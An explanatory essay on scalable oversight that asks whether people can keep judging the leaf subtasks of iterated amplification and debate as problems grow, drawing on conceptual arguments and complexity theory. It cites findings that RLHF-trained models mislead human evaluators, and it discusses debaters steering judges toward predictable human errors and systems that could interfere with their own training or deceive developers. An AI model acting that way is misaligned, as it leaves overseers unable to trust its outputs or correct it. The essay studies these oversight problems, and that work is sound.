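# Whether people can keep judging the subtasks in iterated amplification and debate as problems get harder

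## What the person does in iterated amplification and in debate

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on problems too big for any person to judge as a whole. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. The methods belong to scalable oversight, which is research on how a weaker overseer, usually a person, can supervise a stronger AI system. Each method breaks a large problem into small questions and relies on a person to get those right.

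A decomposition splits a question into smaller ones, called subtasks, whose answers together settle it. Drawn as a tree, a decomposition ends in leaf questions, the subtasks that nobody splits further and that a person has to judge directly. In 2018 it was an open question whether people could keep judging these reliably as the problems got harder, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, still lists it as open.

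### Why asking people directly stops working

Developers need a training signal, a measure of how well a model is doing, to train it. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which proposed iterated amplification, sorts tasks by where that signal comes from. The signal comes from the rules in Go, and people can provide it for labelling images or driving well. Nobody can provide it for designing a city's transit system, because one person cannot take in enough of the problem to say whether a design is good. Developers could wait to see how the system works out, but each data point would then arrive ten years late. They could also use something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but they would risk training a system that manipulates users into giving high ratings.

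Developers could still ask people to judge these problems. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argue that the answers would be unreliable because people have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more computation than a person can do in their head. If the resulting errors were random, more data would average them out, but training pushes the model towards outputs that people wrongly approve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards higher ratings. Approval by human evaluators rose by between 6.0% and 14.3% across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators passed as correct rose from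 41.0% to 65.1% in one question-answering set-up, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The experimenters could count these mistakes only because they had the right answers. On a problem that no person can judge as a whole, they would have seen only the rise in approval.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human feedback removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are ones reviewers miss.

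### A round of iterated amplification

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a large program, a few hundred thousand lines of code, is safe to run on an office computer. No single reviewer can hold all of it in mind. In iterated amplification a person works on the question with several copies of the model that is being trained, and one round goes like this:

1. The person asks a subquestion whose answer would help, such as "Which parts of the program can send data over the network?"
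2. A copy of the model answers. The person reads the answer and asks another subquestion, perhaps "Can any of those parts read saved passwords?", and goes on for a fixed number of turns.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that final answer straight from the original question, with no subquestions in between.
5. The next round begins with copies of the improved model.

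Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, in which a person with helpers can answer harder questions than the person or one copy of the model could alone. Step 4 is the distillation, which trains one fast model to imitate the slow team. Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert, X for the model and Amplify^H(X) for the team. X keeps learning to imitate Amplify^H(X), and the team improves as X does. The purpose of distillation is to limit the work. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a non-profit that studied decomposition, explained in a spring 2018 talk that each further level of helpers multiplies the work, so n levels take on the order of 2^n separate pieces of thinking. With distillation, the person consults only a few copies of the model, each about as capable as the whole team from the previous round.

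At the start the model answers at random, so the person answers questions that need no help, such as whether one line deletes a file, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer questions about a whole function by relying on the model for the lines, and later about a module by relying on the model for the functions. The person never reads the whole program, only small parts of it as needed. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes a similar case, defending a computer network, in which the task is split into smaller questions until one is as simple as whether a specific line in a log file looks suspicious.

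Christiano and colleagues base iterated amplification on one key assumption, that a person directing several copies of the model will get better answers than one copy gives alone. The improvement can be small, since ten copies that do 10% better than one would still give a signal worth learning from, and human organisations often manage more than that. Their experiments did not test this assumption, because a hand-written algorithm took the person's place.

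The person's direct share of the work shrinks quickly. After the first rounds, copies of the model answer most subtasks, including the ones about single lines of code. A second model, H′, learns to predict what the person would ask and conclude, and takes over most of the splitting and combining. H′ then generates most of the training data, but the developers still collect new examples from the person because the answers H′ works with keep changing as X improves.

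So human judgment is both the training data in iterated amplification and the standard for a good answer. A good answer to the question about the program is whatever the person would conclude with all that help; there is no outside measure. Imitation can average out a reviewer's random slips, but it will copy a systematic error, one that people make every time on a given kind of question. If reviewers always judge a certain trick in code to be harmless, the models will learn to do the same, and the mistake will affect every larger answer that depends on that judgment.

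### A debate

Debate starts from the same difficulty. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose a game between two AI systems. Both receive the question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, instructed roughly to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and the developers train the debaters by self-play, as they would train a Go program. In this version neither debater has to lie, because both may answer "safe" if that is the right answer.

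Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about whether the same program is safe. Alice says it is. Bob says it isn't, because its updater could install files from a stranger. Alice replies that the updater accepts only files that carry the maker's signature. Bob replies that it skips the check when a file has no signature at all, and he shows the judge the line where this happens. If Alice disputes his reading, the judge only has to decide what that line does when the signature is missing, without considering the rest of the program.

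OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a summary for general readers, describes this as narrowing towards simpler and simpler factual disputes. The full reason why a program is safe is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows a single path down it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can be good evidence about the tree if both players are strong, because a player with a better line of argument would have taken it. The players also decide when to stop, because a judge who had heard only that the updater could install a stranger's files might feel certain, then change their mind on hearing about signatures. The debate should end when the losing side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

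Debate depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. Human time is expensive, so here too a model that learns to predict human verdicts would soon decide most debates, with people supplying the examples it learns from.

### Who chooses the question

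In iterated amplification, the person or a model imitating the person chooses how to split the problem, so someone working at human level has to think of a good decomposition. A reviewer who doesn't know that files can pass a check because they have no signature may not ask about them, and then the relevant line never comes up. In debate, the opponents choose what to examine, and a strong debater will find that line if it wins the game. Irving and colleagues consider this an apparent advantage of debate, which can work even when finding the right subquestions takes superhuman skill. They add that the advantage disappears if the developers of an amplification system also train its question-asker as an adversary.

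I think the choice has a price, though.

A debater who is losing gains if the judge gets the last question wrong, so if people tend to misread some kind of code, the debater will steer the debate toward it. The opponent can warn the judge, and the hope is that the warning works. Plain amplification doesn't create this incentive, because the model only imitates the team's answers. But Christiano and colleagues expect that many real applications would instead train the model to maximise a reward learned from the team, which would give it an incentive to find answers that merely look right.

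### What has to hold

Both methods need three conditions, and harder problems can break any one of them while leaving the others alone.

Coverage means that some decomposition has only leaf questions a person can judge. Coverage could fail for the program if the program's safety depended on a new kind of encryption whose soundness cannot be reduced to facts about single lines. Ought gives the example of a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who reaches it has built up concepts over many easier problems, and it is unclear how a group of people who each spend fifteen minutes could replace that preparation. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some subtasks of safety research will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They say splitting still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows to what extent that is true.

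Accuracy means that the person correctly judges the leaf questions they are actually asked. A judge who is right about nearly all small questions can still fail if the few they get wrong are the ones that come up. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which narrows to one short inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The inference is small enough to check by its logical form, but they doubt whether people are good at this, and they also worry that people accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that there may be a threshold: debate would correct the faults of a judge above it and magnify those of a judge below it. The paper presents this as an intuition and leaves open which side people fall on. Accuracy could suffer even if leaf questions get no bigger, because stronger debaters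 may get better at finding the ones people misjudge.

Composition means that the leaf judgments add up to a correct answer. Suppose one part of the program writes passwords into a log file, and another part sends that file to the maker after a crash. A reviewer of the first part can truthfully report that it sends nothing out, and a reviewer of the second can truthfully report that it sends only the log. Together the two parts leak the passwords. To find the leak, someone has to ask how the parts interact, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts (ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950).

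Uncertain evidence is even harder to combine. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each suggest an AI system is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Anyone who treats the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the system is safe, even if each paper is sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not handle this problem satisfactorily.

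Different kinds of evidence bear on different conditions. Conceptual argument bears mostly on coverage. It can give an example of a decomposition, or of a problem that seems to resist one, but it cannot show how often people will get the leaves right. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how much work problems take, bears on composition. Researchers model the person as a procedure that answers small questions, and work out how large a problem those answers can settle. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate define the correct answer as whatever the human judges it to be, so their theorems cannot also be evidence that the human's judgments are accurate.

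Experiments with people can measure accuracy, and they can test coverage and composition on particular tasks. But the experimenters need to know the right answers, so they can only use problems that somebody can already solve. A common workaround is information asymmetry, where the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot, and their extra knowledge stands in for greater capability. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence for oversight methods as mixed, and finds that debate helps mainly under this asymmetry. Experiments with models as judges are cheaper, and can show what happens when debaters train against a judge for a long time. Their results apply to people only to the extent that the models make the same mistakes as people.

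## Arguments over whether every hard problem divides into parts a person can judge

Paul Christiano, who worked on the original proposals for both iterated amplification and debate, has made most of the case that every hard problem divides into parts a person can judge. He doesn't claim to know how to divide them all, but he argues that nobody needs to know in advance, because a person with helpers only has to do slightly better at each step than at the step before.

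### Why small improvements might be enough

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano gives the example of a question-answering system, A, that can't answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person with twenty seconds asks A how people measure solubility, then how much salt a litre of water will dissolve (360 grams), then how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together, the person and A form a better system, A⁺, and distilling A⁺ gives the starting point for the next round.

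How far amplification can go depends on what Christiano calls reachability. A system C is reachable from A if A⁺, the amplified version of A, is at least as good as C, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. In the best case, every system is reachable from one that returns nothing. An obstruction divides all systems into a weaker group and a stronger group such that nobody can amplify a member of the weaker group into something as good as any member of the stronger group. Every unreachable system lies behind some obstruction, so a critic who claims that amplification cannot reach every system has to identify an obstruction.

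The end point of iterated amplification resembles an imaginary system called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Nobody can build HCH, but it gives researchers the definite question of what an unlimited number of Hughs could work out if each had only a day, or fifteen minutes.

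Christiano answers that they could work out almost anything, provided Hugh is above some threshold of ability. Above it, more time and more helpers can substitute for more talent, a property he calls universality. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, puts chimpanzees below the threshold and most people above it. Zhu illustrates the idea with Fermat's last theorem. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ, down to 120, makes progress 100 times slower. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion years.

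The multiplication is correct, so the argument depends on the exchange rates. Each rate assumes that the weaker thinker, given enough time, can do anything the stronger one can. If the proof needs even one idea that a person with an IQ of 120 could never form, the argument fails at that level. One person reflecting for two billion years also differs from billions of short shifts by people who start with only written notes. Zhu supports the exchange rates at the highest IQs by pointing out that people with IQs under 180 made most of the progress in mathematics, but those people spent years learning the subject.

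Christiano states the premise that carries the weight in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Both methods seem to depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally cannot understand them. He also tries to define what a team would have to achieve. Let 𝔼¹ be the expectations of the team and 𝔼² those of some computation C, for instance a trained neural network. (A network has expectations here in the loose sense that an observer can infer them from its behaviour.) Let 𝔼 be the expectations of an outside observer. The team dominates C in the observer's eyes if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple property Φ of the two sets of expectations,

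𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Suppose the observer learns that the team estimates a 10% chance that a program has a hidden backdoor, while the network's estimate is 60%. If the team dominates, the observer settles on 10%, because the team has already taken account of any information the network had. A method is universal if, for every computation, it produces a team that dominates that computation, ideally with only slightly more resources than the computation used. Christiano calls the definition preliminary. It also requires only that the observer expect the team to be better informed, so a team could meet it without being better informed.

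### How much context one person should get

A leaf question can come with a lot of context or almost none. Ought calls these high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth settings, and the researcher William Saunders wrote about a "low bandwidth overseer". In checking whether the program from the previous section is safe to run on an office computer, a high-bandwidth reviewer would get whole files, design notes and long explanations, while a low-bandwidth reviewer would get one line of code and a one-sentence question about it.

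Christiano wants small questions mainly for security, though they are also easier to check. *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Extra copies of the person don't protect against this, since ten copies who read the same argument will all fall for it. A one-line question may be too short to contain such an argument.

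He backs this up with a rough calculation. Imagine a person making up questions at random, who half the time imagines some bigger question and picks one of the subquestions it would lead to. Let µ(Q) be the probability that the person comes up with Q, and define the complexity of Q as k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so that strange and specific questions score high. Now split Q into N subquestions, one of which is Q′. The same Q′ can turn up under many different questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on: "When did this happen?" is useful for asking whether an event caused the Great Depression, and also for asking whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. It follows that

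µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

So Q′ is simpler than Q as long as Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. Somebody who sees only Q′ should then have no better than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing that it came from Q, so each subquestion has to leave out about five bits of information about the original. If this holds at every split, the questions keep getting simpler until they are simpler than the simplest attack.

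People could partly test whether such simple questions are safe. Christiano estimates that one person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year. He thinks ten people, with some deliberate searching for attacks, could cover the equivalent of 100 million (10⁸) random questions. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he isn't sure where in between the attacks would begin. He is also certain that this definition of complexity is not the right one.

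The calculation also shows that making a question safer removes information about where it came from, and sometimes the answer depends on that information. Christiano credits the researcher Wei Dai with the example of translation. Someone who speaks two languages has learned from an enormous number of examples, and may be able to use that knowledge only by reading the whole sentence. If no translator ever sees a whole sentence, the translations get worse. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. *Capability amplification* gives an abstract example of the same problem. A person's brain holds a random yes-or-no function, and the only way to learn its value for an input is to read that input to the person at one bit per second. No number of copies of the person, each working for N seconds, can reveal the value for an input longer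 than N bits.

Christiano replies that he would accept the loss and split the task anyway. He would rely on an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common questions. The system could still use a translator's skill, but only as outside evidence to weigh, like a dictionary. He leaves open whether enough copies of this overseer could reason about everything else.

Christiano's later definition of universality makes this harder to settle. An observer who knows French will not regard a team that has lost its French as better informed, so the team isn't universal from that observer's viewpoint. Christiano suggests evaluating the team from an equally limited viewpoint. In a discussion below *Towards formalizing universality*, he compares this to asking whether someone who knew little chemistry would expect a system to be safe. He thinks a yes should be reassuring, even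 though the system might cause a disaster that a chemist would have predicted. He admits that this risks begging the question, because somebody still has to decide that the limited viewpoint is good enough.

How much this matters depends on the task. A reviewer checking whether a line deletes files loses little by seeing only that line. But a reviewer looking for the password leak in the previous section needs to see both the part of the program that writes the log and the part that sends it. Ought expects the best setting to give people at least slightly more than the one- or two-sentence messages in its examples, and leaves the amount to experiments.

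### Workers who follow rules they don't understand

The obstruction that most interests Christiano involves concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy of the person to grasp. For example, many copies of someone who has never learned calculus, each working for a single day, might be asked to write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any copy to learn the theory. The understanding would have to be spread across the copies, who would still need to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano says this sounds hard and offers no solution.

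Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known critic of Christiano's approach, builds his challenge on a similar case. His workers start with arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He grants that they could do it by following instructions to simulate, by hand, a computer running an AI that invents the method. But then their good intentions would have no effect, because none of them could tell whether the system was using the method for good or for harm. He compares them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces fluent Chinese by following rules for arranging characters, without understanding any of it.

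Ought accepts that a tree of short questions can carry out any algorithm, so the tree will fail on a problem only if people doing short tasks cannot come up with the right algorithm. People's ability to run any program by hand is therefore very weak evidence that every hard problem divides into parts a person can judge.

Christiano replies that he has never claimed that a group of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning as a whole. In his view, particular optimisation pressures cause a system to turn against its users, and the aim is to make the group more capable without introducing those pressures. He proposes to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which his intuitions and Yudkowsky's differ, and trying them. But one of his own examples supports Yudkowsky's side. A group might ask "What does the user want?" and then ask which behaviour is best according to those wants. Each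 question looks harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues its picture of the user's wants and stops cooperating with the user. To prevent this, the people involved would have to know which kinds of optimisation cause trouble, and *Universality and security amplification* relies mainly on future theoretical work to find out.

Zhu replies differently, with a version of HCH in which all the copies can read and write a shared memory. Knowledge would build up in the memory while the people worked like ants in a colony, though Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details. Ought has a rough plan for its own hard case, the problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. Workers would turn the statements in the earlier chapters into explicit data structures, and later workers could ask whether one statement implies another. Ought acknowledges that this resembles "Good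 Old-Fashioned AI", the older research programme that tried to write knowledge out as symbols. It hopes to succeed where that programme failed because it can plan for exponentially large computations, which a trained model would imitate without anyone running them.

The ant colony may answer the question about ability, but it doesn't answer most of Yudkowsky's point about judgment. A worker can check that one line follows from another by rule 12 without knowing whether rule 12 belongs in the argument. For coverage to hold, someone must also be able to judge whether the rule belongs, from notes they can understand within a day. Neither Christiano nor Zhu works through an example of this for a subject as deep as relativity.

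### Who finds the decomposition

A problem can have a decomposition that no one is able to find. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that factoring a problem is the hard part, so a method that leaves the factoring to an ordinary person leaves out most of the work. An example from Ought's talk supports him. A group could judge whether two sentences contradict each other by computing the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases. Ought concedes in the talk that designing this decomposition is substantially harder than understanding the sentences.

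The reply is that the person can also use the system to decide how to divide the problem. The person asks "What approach should we take to problem 1?", gets back an approach, and then asks for the result of applying it. With a larger budget for the first question, the approach can change completely, and the person can also ask how to look for approaches. In Zhu's sketch of how this might work in mathematics, making progress on a problem splits into thinking of angles of attack and trying each one. Thinking of angles then splits into looking at features of the problem and asking whether anyone has solved something similar.

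That sketch would fit nearly any problem, which is a reason to be careful with it. A person can ask "Have I solved anything similar?", but the answers may not help with a problem that needs a new idea, and asking how to find approaches doesn't remove that doubt. Evidence has to come from trying, as it did in later experiments where people worked on parts of a problem.

Brute force guarantees a decomposition for some tasks. A group can choose a move in Go by searching the tree of possible games, with one easy question at each position. But the number of questions grows exponentially, and Ought notes that automating 90% of them would not help much, because the remaining tenth would still be too many. A model would have to learn to answer for whole branches. The person would then judge a few positions and trust the model's summary of the rest.

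Wentworth's objection applies less to debate because the debaters do the searching, but the judge still has to understand the subquestion they arrive at.

### Concepts the judge lacks, and knowledge with no steps

Irving and colleagues warn that some arguments may need concepts the judge doesn't have. Their method for shortening long arguments may not solve this problem. In this method, a debater states the conclusion of the first half of the argument, the debaters choose which half to examine, and they repeat this until they disagree about one step. The halfway conclusion has to be a sentence, and in a new branch of physics that sentence may contain words the judge doesn't understand.

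The debaters could define the words. This should work for a concept that can be explained in familiar terms in a page or two, and the other debater can attack a dishonest definition. It's less clear what happens when each definition depends on ten others and the judge would need a course to absorb them. The judge can then check the form of a step but not whether it makes sense, like the workers with rule 12.

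Some knowledge doesn't break down into steps. Beth Barnes and Christiano distinguish what a model has worked out by reasoning from what it has learned from patterns in data. A debater can lay out reasoning for the judge to examine. But suppose a model trained on millions of programs classifies an update as likely malicious, and its classifications are right far more often than chance. If the other debater asks why, the only explanation may be a vast number of small statistical associations that no person could follow.

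*Towards formalizing universality* works through cases of increasing difficulty. In an easy case, a program predicts well using deductions from a few rules, such as that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he lies. A team that can see the past data can calculate how probable the data would be if the rules were true, use Bayes' theorem to conclude that the rules are probably true, and then repeat the deductions itself.

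In the hard case, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under mathematical constraints and reading off one entry. The other rows represent facts about the world, but they aren't labeled. A team can soon learn that the forecasts are good. To learn all the facts the table represents, the team also has to work out what each row refers to, by searching for an interpretation that would explain both the constraints and the forecasts' success. Christiano hopes that this search is not much harder than the one that found the program. He calls the discussion speculative and doesn't expect every good way of reasoning to have an understandable argument behind it. He worries much more about opaque methods that work than about AI systems that design other AI systems.

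When a problem can't be broken down any further, a person can always fall back on the track record. Zhu reports that Christiano has made a similar point about translation, where people may at some point have to accept that one thing commonly leads to another. A track record is a reasonable basis for trusting stock market forecasts, which anybody can check the next day. It is a much weaker basis for judging whether a new AI system will deceive its developers once it has the chance, because the only track record comes from situations where it was safe to find out.

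### Judgments without criteria, and evidence that overlaps

Bowkis and colleagues apply these doubts to research on whether the next AI system is safe, which developers want to hand over to AI. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy if they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Their concern is with fuzzy tasks in which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted a light-carrying aether for which they had no good evidence, and gave it up only after the work of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein in 1905. Developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous system is safe may deploy it before later evidence corrects them.

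Splitting such research into subtasks produces questions like "How relevant is an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, to whether the next system is scheming?" The question is short, and a person can read everything it refers to, but no fact that a debater could point to settles it. Even tasks that look well defined involve choices of this kind, such as which behaviours an automated test should check for.

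A small calculation shows how much harm can come from a hidden shared assumption like the one behind the ten safety papers. Suppose that two laboratories test a program, and that half of similar programs are unsafe. Safe programs always pass each test, and so do one in five unsafe programs. A reviewer of the first report correctly says that a pass lowers the chance that the program is unsafe from 50% to about 17% (0.2 divided by 1.2). A reviewer of the second report correctly says the same.

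If the tests are independent, one unsafe program in 25 passes both, and the chance that this program is unsafe falls to about 4%. But suppose both laboratories ran the program on a computer with no internet connection, and the unsafe programs that pass are the ones that steal passwords only when they are online. Then the same programs pass both tests, so the second result adds no information and the chance stays at 17%, even though neither reviewer made a mistake. With ten such reports, anyone who assumed independence would put the chance at about one in ten million, when it would still be 17%.

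With two reports, the problem is easy to fix by adding a subtask that asks whether they share a blind spot. But ten reports form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group can be dependent even when no two of its members are. The dependencies can also change. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

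Debate helps somewhat here, because a debater attacking the safety claim has good reason to mention the missing internet connection. The judge then has to decide how much the two reports overlap, which is a probability that may depend on many others. Bowkis and colleagues observe that debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if all the parts are true, but evidence about safety doesn't combine so simply.

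They suggest mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another with networks of probabilities, as engineers do. They also suggest that an AI system could write a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research, so that people would have less to combine. Letting an AI system pick the most important papers would also reduce the number, but people would then be trusting its choice. I think this is the most serious of the objections to coverage and composition, because it doesn't depend on exotic concepts or mistaken reviewers, and it would arise in the first safety assessment that rested on more than a handful of experiments.

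### Proofs that software checks

Mathematics is the most favourable case because mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must then follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Nobody needs to read the proof, even if it runs to a hundred thousand lines and uses ideas that no person has seen before. People can still misjudge ordinary written proofs, since AI models already produce convincing proofs that are false.

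A formal proof is a decomposition in which software checks all the leaf questions, and the rules of logic guarantee that correct steps lead to a correct conclusion. Christiano writes in *Towards formalizing universality* that if he built an automated mathematician whose proofs had to pass a checker, his trust would come more from understanding why the method works than from its track record. He could not trust the stock-market program in this way.

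The person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant, and the two can differ in small ways. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that assumes a − b = 0 therefore covers every case in which a is no larger than b, although it looks as if it covers only equal numbers. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so the person's task grows much more slowly than the difficulty of the problem. It still grows, because a statement in an advanced field depends on layers of definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

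Outside mathematics, the hard part is judging the statement being proved. Suppose a developer wants a proof that the office program never sends passwords to anyone, and writes this formally as "no stored password ever appears in the data the program sends". Software could accept a proof of that statement even if the program compresses a log file containing passwords and then sends it. The passwords would still leave the computer, but in compressed form, which the statement doesn't cover. A person would catch this only if they thought of compression while reading the statement, and checking the proof would not prompt them to.

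## What complexity theory proves if the person answers small questions correctly

A proof checker cannot verify most plans, because some of their steps need a person's judgment. Complexity theorists can still work out how much of such a plan a person has to check, assuming the person answers every small question correctly.

### The plan as a program and the person as an oracle

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. In the theory, this plan is a program, though it is written in ordinary sentences. Software can do the statistics, but a person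 answers questions such as "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?" The theory treats the person as an oracle, which takes a question of limited length and returns yes or no.

M^O(x) is the answer somebody gets by carrying out the plan M on the original question x, with the person O answering each question along the way. The full record of this work, called the transcript, has T steps. Somebody with unlimited patience could check every step. The theorems are about how few steps a person needs to check if two AI systems argue over the transcript.

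This assumes coverage and accuracy, since the plan already exists and the box's answers count as correct. Only composition still needs to be proved.

### From NP to PSPACE

Complexity theorists call an amount of time or memory polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, and they use this as a rough test of what is feasible. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. NEXP is like NP, except that checking the proof may take exponential time, so the proof can be exponentially long.

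Irving and colleagues matched complexity classes to ways of supervising an AI system, modeling the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm. A judge who answers questions alone can handle P. If an AI system proposes an answer with evidence and the judge checks it, the pair can handle NP. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there an argument x that survives every reply y?" Each further turn lets the question include another layer of reply, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for all of PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

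Barnes and Christiano later extended this result to NEXP by adding cross-examination, which lets the judge question separate copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

Iterated amplification can in theory solve the same problems as debate, because splitting questions to a polynomial depth also gives PSPACE, but it can need more levels. In a debate over the best of 1,048,576 holiday destinations, Alice names one, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge compares the two. Amplification needs 20 levels if it splits the question into comparisons of pairs.

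Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and they don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. They take them to mean that a weak judge need not limit a strong system. But the theorem allows the designer to choose a judge that suits the problem, and a designer can't choose how human judges think.

### A million steps in twenty rounds

The central trick is halving, which a counting problem can illustrate. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about how many primes there are below 1,048,576. The computation checks one number per step, starting at 0, and adds 1 to a running total whenever the number is prime, so it takes 1,048,576 steps. The correct total is 82,025, but Alice says it is 82,026.

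1. Alice has to state the running total at the halfway point, after 524,288 steps. She gives the correct figure, 43,390, which commits her to 38,636 primes in the second half, one too many.
2. Bob has done the count himself, so he says that the error is in the second half. If Alice had put a false total at the halfway point, he would have named the first half.
3. Alice gives the total at the midpoint of the second half, Bob again names the part with the error, and they go on like this.
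4. After 20 rounds one number is left, say 999,999, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge divides it by three and Bob wins.

Alice cannot avoid being caught, because if her total for a stretch of numbers is false, her total for at least one of its halves must be false too. If she had told the truth, the final step would have been correct whichever halves Bob picked.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count much larger sets and to simulate any process whose steps are easy to check. A step can also be a human judgment. For example, the debaters could count the flawed studies among a million, and the judge would have to assess one study.

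| Steps in the computation | Rounds of debate | Steps the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,073,741,824 | 30 | 1 |

Making the computation 1,024 times longer adds ten rounds to the debate but doesn't make the leaf question any larger. This is the strongest theoretical reason to think people can keep judging subtasks as problems get harder. If a problem is hard only because it takes many steps, the debaters handle the extra difficulty.

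A problem can also get harder because its individual steps get harder. The theory allows the longest question put to the oracle to grow with the original problem. That question's length depends on the plan, so halving doesn't shorten it. The judge also has to look at what Alice writes at each midpoint, which is a single number in the prime count but could be thousands of pages of notes halfway through a research project.

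Cross-examination removes this second burden. Alice commits to the whole transcript, Bob points to one step, and the judge reads only that step and the parts of the transcript it depends on.

### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win, which no real model can do.

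Doubly efficient debate, the subject of the paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires the honest side to win with little more work than the computation itself takes, even if the dishonest side uses unlimited computation. For a computation of T steps, the limit on the honest side's work is proportional to T log T. In the prime count, Bob repeats at most 524,288 steps in the first round. This maximum halves each round, so he repeats at most 1,048,575 steps in total.

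If the person always gives the same answer to the same question, the judge needs a fixed number of human answers, however large T is. With cross-examination, the judge checks one step, which contains at most one question for the person. As a possible application, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe training a model to draft contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Raters would see the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

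Their theorems also cover a plan that a debater proposes. For example, if asked whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice would write a plan, justify each part and carry it out, and Bob could attack any step of the justification or the work. This partly answers the objection that ordinary people may be unable to find a good decomposition. It holds only if people could have checked Alice's whole argument by reading it carefully enough.

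### When people answer differently

Real people don't always agree. If 75% of reviewers would say that a study has a clear flaw, the oracle returns yes with probability 0.75, so an answer in the transcript is partly random. Irving and colleagues had seen that this breaks the halving method, because a dishonest Alice could choose how the random answers came out. Every answer she wrote down would be plausible by itself, but the overall result would be extremely unlikely.

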